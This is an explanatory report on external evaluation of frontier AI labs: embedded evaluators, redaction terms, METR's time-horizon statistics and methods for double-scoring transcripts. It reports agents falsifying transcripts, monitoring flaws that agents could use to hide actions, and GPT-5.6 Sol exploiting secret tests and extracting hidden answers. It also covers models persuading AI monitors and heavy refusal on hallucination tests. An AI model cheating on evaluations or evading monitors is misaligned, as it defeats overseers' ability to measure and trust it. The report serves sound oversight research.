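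The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated, so even a perfect reader could have been misled in places. All the falsification the team saw was small in scale. Outside investigators could better guard against this by comparing transcripts with separate records, such as network traffic logs. But Charnock and colleagues note that the team had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The team also could not query the internal model involved.

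These limits affected which questions the analysts could answer. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that a full investigation should establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular parts of their training had caused the behaviour. Answering the first question would require running the model again. The scope OpenAI had set excluded incidents during training, the later compromise of the company's own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

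The resulting 91-page report mostly covers a single week. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers about two months in less depth. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the public has only the company's account of most of those two months. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the attack that METR and Redwood investigated as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

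Still, the team published on 26 August, 28 days after arriving and ten days after the last visit, much faster than METR had published its Frontier Risk Report. The team credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and giving it unusually high rate limits on the models. Embedded analysts can evidently work quickly if the developer cooperates, but this team had to discover for itself that the first data were incomplete.

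### Can six people cover a company?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's six-person team at Anthropic is too small to audit a frontier AI lab. He says large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results, so some things will go unreviewed. He says he has seen small teams of security auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach and then present the results as assurance about the whole.

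Six people can find serious flaws even though, as Krell points out, they can't read everything. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Two researchers then found several more at OpenAI in about the same time, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Six people working 46 weeks a year on nothing else could complete about 90 projects the size of METR's first one. They will complete far fewer because they also have to review documents and write reports.

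A small team is much less suited to showing that a company has no serious problems. Suppose the team inspects 20 of a developer's internal systems, chosen at random from a large number. If 10% of the systems have a serious gap in monitoring, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only 1% have one, the chance falls to about 18%. Finding no gaps would therefore be fairly good evidence that they are uncommon, but poor evidence that there are none.

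METR could make its findings easier to interpret by listing the systems it examined and explaining how it chose them. It should choose some at random and others by its own judgement of where the danger is greatest. If Anthropic's staff suggested most of the topics, readers could infer little about the systems METR didn't examine, even if it examined many.

Krell also wants Anthropic to increase the number of embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. This seems sensible, though how much Anthropic uses AI internally may be a better guide than capability, because it largely determines how much activity there is to check. More funding alone might not supply enough evaluators, since METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

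Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six people and will stay for only four months, but its four claims all concern one kind of misbehaviour. Six people may well be able to answer that narrower question, though the answer would not be a verdict on OpenAI's safety in general.

### Who decides what the public reads

The companies' public promises went further than their initial negotiating positions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly changed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced that it would not veto METR's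 findings.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

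Anthropic understandably wants to start carefully with an unfamiliar evaluator, but its right to approve first-tier reports could let it hide a bad result. If it blocked publication, the public might never learn that the review had taken place. Anthropic could lessen this problem by announcing every review when it begins, so that readers would at least notice if no report followed.

METR's two summer projects at OpenAI had very different publication terms. The Hugging Face investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the team included marked paraphrases of some of the others. The public version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the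 conclusions, except where noted.

The test of OpenAI's monitoring had stricter terms, although the two projects overlapped. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The summary came out on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. Some delay may have been useful, because publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent. METR and Redwood both said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

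Developers can also influence a report without redacting it. The Hugging Face team edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, which affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. A right to contest redactions does not prevent evaluators from softening their own wording.

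In November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR said that some key findings were missing. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that evidence for the claim about bottlenecks exists, but they can't judge how strong it is.

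UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the things Anthropic may redact. An analysis of what limits the speed of research doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, so the full list may be longer. Or the study may have had its own terms, since it took 11 weeks and probably began before Anthropic announced the October agreement. The companies should publish their full lists of grounds for redaction so that outsiders can check whether they follow them.

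### Commercial ties

In September, the AI Evaluator Forum set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation in a public letter. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October. The letter calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. It also says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on the evaluator's findings.

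The consulting company Accenture is a difficult case. Anthropic announced on 18 September that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. The letter doesn't forbid a developer from paying for an evaluation, so a fixed fee might be acceptable. But a partner in a project this large has a lot to lose if a harsh report damages the relationship. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports.

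Anthropic says it is paying now because the work is urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Until then, it would help if Accenture published its fee, the terms on which Anthropic can end the contract, and any other business it does with Anthropic.

METR does not have this problem because it pays for its own embedded work. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That reply addresses direct payments but not personal connections. METR could address that concern by disclosing such connections for each member of the embedded team.

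Goodfire's position at OpenAI is closer to a contractor's. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Its work may be excellent, but helping a developer debug its training runs is a different job from judging whether those runs are safe, and Kalkar and colleagues would keep the two jobs separate.

The developers also choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they must give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. The White House accord encourages companies to use an independent evaluator but doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so for now these terms depend on each contract.

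### What GovAI's proposal would add

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices in designing an embedded assessment: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long the assessment lasts, when it takes place, what terms govern it, what they publish, and how they escalate serious concerns. Their recommendations are closer to Anthropic's arrangement than to OpenAI's, but go further than either.

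They recommend that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and should get anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. METR has roughly this kind of access at Anthropic. None of OpenAI's four assessments centres on what its agents are permitted to do, and Apollo starts with selected material.

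The paper also calls for continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Until this is feasible, it accepts periodic reviews of flexible length. Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement, while Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI describes these assessments as a first phase, so it may extend them.

METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring is a good argument for continuous access. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The public summary came out three months later and described an old version. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Evaluators still working inside OpenAI could have tested the fixes within days.

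A drawback of permanent evaluators is that the developer's staff have time to learn what the evaluators usually check. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option. Evaluators who already have laptops and passes could, for example, choose a system one morning and ask to see its logs that afternoon.

The paper recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, covering the findings, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any earlier recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Apollo plans a similar pace during its project, with one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. METR says its work at Anthropic included reviews of two sections of the August risk report, published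 on 20 October and 5 November. Transluce's work will be less visible because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Publishing findings quarterly is too slow in an emergency, such as when evaluators discover that agents are evading a monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues therefore want each developer to make a senior employee formally responsible for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress.

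Under the terms that METR and Apollo have described, their main remedy is to tell readers publicly about redactions or missing evidence. A route to the board would be more useful for urgent problems, and it would not expose trade secrets. It would work best with a deadline, perhaps 48 hours for a live safety problem, after which the evaluators could go to the board without the responsible employee's agreement. Board members may still side with management, especially if fixing the problem would delay a product. The paper proposes that as embedded assessments mature, evaluators should take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's governance has failed to address them. The contract would have to let evaluators share confidential evidence with that body.

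Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods to protect developers' secrets when evaluators move on. Someone who spends six months at one developer and then has to wait six months before joining another can do embedded work only half the time. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would need two teams and replacements for each. Requiring a longer wait for people who saw training methods than for those who saw only transcripts and monitoring records would protect the most valuable secrets while taking up less of evaluators' time.

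## Interpreting the results and checking the interpretation

Two analysts can read the same transcripts, agree on what happened in each run and still report very different results. For example, METR published the result of its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules.

### One set of runs, three results

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR estimates a model's chance of completing a task as

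p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, p is 50%. METR looks for the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. With a low β, the curve is shallow, and the model becomes reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

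This calculation counts every run as a pass or a fail, so METR has to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

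| Treatment of cheating runs | What the rule assumes | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | The model could not have solved the task honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | The model would have done as well in these runs as in its honest ones | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Any way of getting the answer shows the skill | Over 270 hours | None given |

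Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the analyst discards the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats all ten times, discarding those runs leaves no data on the task. This happened with several of METR's long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The upper limit of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

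Evaluators can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, but all three choices rest on unsafe assumptions. Counting it as a failure could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that finds a shortcut may never try to solve the task legitimately. Counting it as a success confuses skill at the task with skill at breaking the test. Discarding it assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but a model may cheat more when it is stuck.

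METR considered none of the figures robust because they depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The two higher estimates are also far outside the range its tasks can measure. No task in the suite takes a human more than about 30 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Even the lowest estimate depends on detection, since a run with undetected cheating counts as a success. METR also says that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Another team could therefore get a different cheating rate from the same model.

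METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment is plausible, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it.

The cheating also raised questions about the model's character. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites an Apollo Research finding that complicates this reading. GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may be worse at recognising tests, or it may have learned not to mention them. METR itself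 observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, which makes the first explanation less convincing.

METR also wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means METR could take frequent misbehaviour as a sign of good monitoring and rare misbehaviour as a sign of hidden danger. An evaluator who argues this way should say in advance what evidence would count against the developer. One option is to deliberately have a model misbehave covertly and see whether the developer's monitoring catches it.

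### A wrong assumption in the curve

Errors in the statistics are harder to notice than a scoring rule, which anyone who reads the method can see. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected all its time horizons. Alexander Barry of METR explained the mistake in a note later that month (METR, 2026).

The mistake involved regularisation, a penalty that statisticians use to stop a calculation from fitting noise. METR's software chose h and β to maximise C × L − β², where L measures how well the curve fits the results and C was set to 10. The β² term penalised steep curves, so all the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. METR increased C to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible and lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

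METR's note doesn't say who found the mistake. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so an outsider could have found it, but nothing shows that one did. The case is therefore weak evidence for the value of open data. It does show that an error can affect every published figure without making any of them look odd.

Barry then tested other choices that a reasonable analyst could have made. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to these choices.

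| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (the corrected standard method) | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Surprisingly, the first change, which gives the model better results on short tasks, lowers its estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures allows a steeper curve, which reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

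The human times are uncertain because people differ in speed and because METR often has to guess how long a task takes. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR (2026) reports that only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more have measured human times. The adjustment for these errors is rough, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

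Leaving out the public tasks is a way to check whether models did well because they had seen those tasks in training. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because it did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised the research tasks. Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the horizon estimate.

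Nearly all these results fall within the wide confidence intervals METR had already published. In a separate note on the limitations of time horizon (METR, 2026), METR puts the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction and says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. By comparison, the choice of rule for handling cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate by a factor of more than 20.

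### What outsiders did with the open data

Outside critics have used METR's public files to find several weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* used the published task list to show that only 14 tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were advancing. Those tasks strongly influenced estimates of that year's progress.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* checked which tasks models could have seen in training. It identified 35 of the 46 families of related tasks from HCAST, the largest part of METR's suite. Of those 35 families, eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions and another ten of tasks that were public without their solutions, for a total of 60%. Barry counts only about 15% of tasks as public. The two figures could both be right, because *Against the METR graph* counted families in METR's original suite, while Barry counted individual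 tasks in the larger suite that replaced it. They may also define "public" differently.

The most thorough challenge came from *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which reanalysed the data with item response theory, a method from educational testing. METR's model treats all tasks that take humans the same amount of time as equally hard. Item response theory gives each task its own difficulty, just as one five-minute exam question can be much harder than another. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis estimated an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. It also found that steady exponential and faster-than-exponential growth fit the data about equally well, although they imply very different forecasts.

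In the comments, people who work with METR disputed the author's claim that METR's 80% horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. They said METR's method comes closer to describing a randomly chosen task. The author conceded that the original claim was wrong but did not fully accept their alternative. One commenter, a statistician, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas the reanalysis got much shorter ones.

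The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were guesses. The reanalysis treated these guesses as measured times, so errors in them looked like real differences in difficulty. The statistician could propose this explanation because the public data mark which times are guesses. But the data give only an average time for each task, and the reanalysis's author said that calculating the uncertainty properly required each person's time. Publishing anonymized individual times would let outsiders test the explanation without revealing any test questions.

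### Reviewing the developer's argument

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran its own tests and built its own argument about the risk. An external evaluator can also review the developer's argument. A reviewer can see internal evidence that no outside test would produce, but the developer chooses which dangers to discuss and how to frame them. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since 2025, and those reviews illustrate the strengths and limits of this approach.

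METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took 69 days from the first official draft to publication. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that help to cause a later catastrophe. It made three main claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
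- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. It also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the developer confirms or denies with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought.

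The checklist led to the most important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report and proposed steps to reduce such pressure on future models. Testing the finished model would not easily have revealed this possible pressure, and Anthropic apparently didn't know about it when it first answered.

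METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but a single interview would probably miss a problem that only a few people knew about. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than into earlier models.

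METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but had three significant objections to the reasoning. The first was that a model might hide bad goals without reasoning about them in words, especially after training that discouraged it from writing such thoughts down. The second was that the model might also recognise tests without reasoning about them in words, so its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests could be misleading. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

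METR accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and METR had experience with earlier models. These reasons will weaken as models improve, so METR could reject a similar argument about a stronger model even if its objections were the same. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the issues, which is a success for the process, but readers of the final version can't see exactly what Anthropic first argued.

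METR's next review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dealt with this problem better. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions it had received on 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later version and promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinion. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, finds the evidence generally clear but says more analysis would improve some parts.

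In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) doubted the survey evidence because its own research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. The second objection is more basic, because even perfect survey answers about full automation would not have shown that the risk was low if partial automation could also cause harm.

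That review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart on the same day it published the review. A careful review of a developer's argument can be out of date by the time it comes out, unless the argument also covers the next model.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report twice in the autumn. One review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the other returned to the risks of automated research. Repeated reviews of the same subject let the public check whether the developer acts on criticism. This would be easier if reviewers began each review by listing the earlier objections and saying whether the developer had resolved, rejected or ignored each one.

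### Recommendations on gpt-oss

METR also reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, before their release in August 2025. Attackers can fine-tune such models to remove their safeguards, and OpenAI can't recall them once they are released. OpenAI therefore trained its own dangerous versions to estimate how much an attacker could achieve in biology and hacking. SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method too.

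According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent. OpenAI clarified its paper, ran new analyses and improved its reporting. It declined other recommendations, including those to build better scaffolds for the models and to drop ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark that a reviewer had criticised. METR published a summary of its own recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up that October.

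The share of recommendations accepted is a poor measure of how seriously a developer took a review. Ten requests for clearer wording matter less than one request for a better scaffold, because a weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look safe. A developer that declines a recommendation should explain why and estimate how much accepting it might have changed the result. Reviewers can then say whether they still agree with the conclusion.

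### When separate teams test the same models

OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models on 27 August 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own tests and relaxed some safeguards on its models so the other could test them. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact). OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

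Whether the refusals are good depends on the scoring rule, as this invented example shows.

| Result on 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 10 |
| Refusals | 0 | 70 |
| Correct share of all questions | 50% | 20% |
| Correct share of answered questions | 50% | 67% |

Model A is more useful if a wrong answer does little harm, but Model B is better for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous. Two teams could therefore agree on all 100 labels and still rank the models in opposite orders.

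OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons because each company had different access to the models and knew its own models much better. Either company may therefore have unintentionally tested its rival's models less well. The exercise did not show how closely the two companies' judgements matched, because they used different tests. The companies could find out by exchanging a few hundred transcripts and scoring them under both sets of rules.

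Government institutes have come closer to using a shared method. The International Network, which UK AISI coordinates in 2026, ran three joint exercises in its first year or so. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and hallucinations about supplied documents. The second tested two models' safeguards in ten languages and compared an automated judge's verdicts with those of human readers. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

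The institutes learned mainly about grading from the second and third exercises. Human readers remained necessary because automated judges made mistakes, more often in some languages than in others. A reader who knows the language can tell whether an answer is harmful, harmless or garbled, which an automated judge trained mostly on English may be unable to do. The exercises are weaker evidence about whether independent teams would reach the same result, because the lead institutes did much of the work.

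The Network's members agree that evaluators should specify what they are testing for before developing a test, and should check the test's quality, for example by analysing transcripts. They have not agreed on whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm. Without a shared risk model, two institutes could accept the same score but disagree about whether it indicates danger, and neither more data nor better grading would resolve the disagreement.

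### A procedure for settling disagreements

Evaluators can find out early whether a disagreement concerns the facts, the scoring rule or the conclusion. In the invented example below, a developer has promised to add safeguards if its model completes at least 45% of a set of hacking tasks without cheating. Two teams use the same 200 transcripts to decide whether the model reached that threshold.

Before the run, the teams write down the 45% threshold and what counts as success and as cheating. They also commit in writing to count cheating runs as failures and to report two alternative results, one with those runs discarded and one with them counted as successes. If they later discover an unforeseen kind of cheating, they can change the rules, but they publish the results under both the old and new rules.

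**Have both teams score the same transcripts separately.** Neither team sees the other's labels until it has finished. They label the runs as follows.

| | Team B: cheating | Team B: no cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A: cheating** | 20 | 12 |
| **Team A: no cheating** | 8 | 160 |

**Measure the agreement.** The teams agree on 180 of 200 transcripts, or 90%. This sounds better than it is, because most runs contain no cheating and the teams would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

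κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Team A labels 16% of the runs as cheating and Team B labels 14%, so pₑ is 0.16 × 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.86, or about 74%. Kappa is then about 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A simpler figure is also worth reporting: of the 40 runs that at least one team called cheating, the teams agreed on only half.

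**The teams should check whether their disagreement affects the decision.** Suppose the model appeared to succeed in 120 runs, including all 40 of those. Team A subtracts 32 cheating runs and gets 88 successes without cheating, or 44%. Team B subtracts 28 and gets 92, or 46%. Only Team B's score is above the threshold. If the threshold were 60%, both scores would be below it, and the teams could leave the disagreement unresolved.

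**Teams should find the cause of a disagreement and rerun the test if possible.** A third reader finds that in 15 of the 20 disputed transcripts, the model read a test file that the instructions had not clearly forbidden. The teams would do better to clarify the instructions, block access to the file and rerun those tasks than to argue for weeks about whether this was cheating. A rerun also provides evidence of whether the model can do the tasks honestly, which relabelling the transcripts cannot.

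**If the teams still differ, the report should give both scores.** It should also explain the cause of the difference and say that the evidence doesn't settle whether the model crossed the threshold. Averaging the scores would give exactly 45%, which would meet the threshold even though neither team found that result. The developer should decide before the test what it will do in this situation. The cautious choice is to add the safeguards whenever either team's score reaches the threshold.

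**Reviewers should say whether redactions affect their conclusions.** In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's redactions, METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between secrecy and transparency was reasonable, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text, so readers knew which passages were incomplete. METR also said that the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power used to train Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report described the kind of information Anthropic had shared on these points.

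Double scoring 200 transcripts takes each team 50 hours if each transcript takes 15 minutes. With a larger set, both teams could score a random sample and, if they agree well on it, divide the rest. Both teams should still score any run that could change the verdict. This procedure would have made METR's uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol easier to interpret, but it would not have given a precise time horizon, since the suite had too few long tasks that the model attempted honestly.

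### Checking an AI reader by hand

Few teams can read every transcript, so AI models usually read them first. METR runs each model it tests about six times on each task, for a total of over 1,000 runs per model. AI models, a keyword search and METR's staff flag possible cheating. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

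Checking flagged transcripts removes false alarms but does not show how much cheating the AI reader missed. To estimate that, people also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Suppose an AI reader flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and people confirm cheating in 80 of them. They then read a random 100 of the 900 unflagged transcripts and find cheating in two. This suggests that about 18 of the 900 contain cheating, so the AI reader caught about 80 of 98 cases, or 82%.

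This estimate is uncertain because it depends on two cases. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed runs is about five to 63, which puts the detection power between 56% and 94%. Even if people had found no cheating in their sample, up to about 27 of the unflagged runs could still contain some. A larger sample gives a better estimate, and evaluators can improve it further by taking more of the sample from long tasks, where one missed case most affects the time horizon. They would then need to weight the results to account for the uneven sampling.

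People checking the AI reader's verdicts should judge the transcripts before seeing its verdicts or explanations, since a confident explanation could persuade them. The model being judged can also persuade the AI reader, as METR found when investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators could test for this by having the AI reader judge some transcripts twice, once with the chain of thought and once with only the actions. A person should then read any transcript on which the verdict changes. Evaluators should not leave out the chain of thought altogether, because it often contains the best evidence of cheating.

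Planted cases provide another test, but they have to resemble the behaviour that matters. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on MALT, its own dataset of misbehaviour by AI agents. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided against this because the behaviour in MALT did not closely match what the monitors were looking for. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's auditing trials, in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

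Evaluators also need to repeat these checks when they test a new model. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to complete a hidden side task while another model watched for it, and detection depended on the relative strength of the two models. An AI reader that caught 82% of one model's cheating may catch much less of its successor's, even if the reader hasn't changed.
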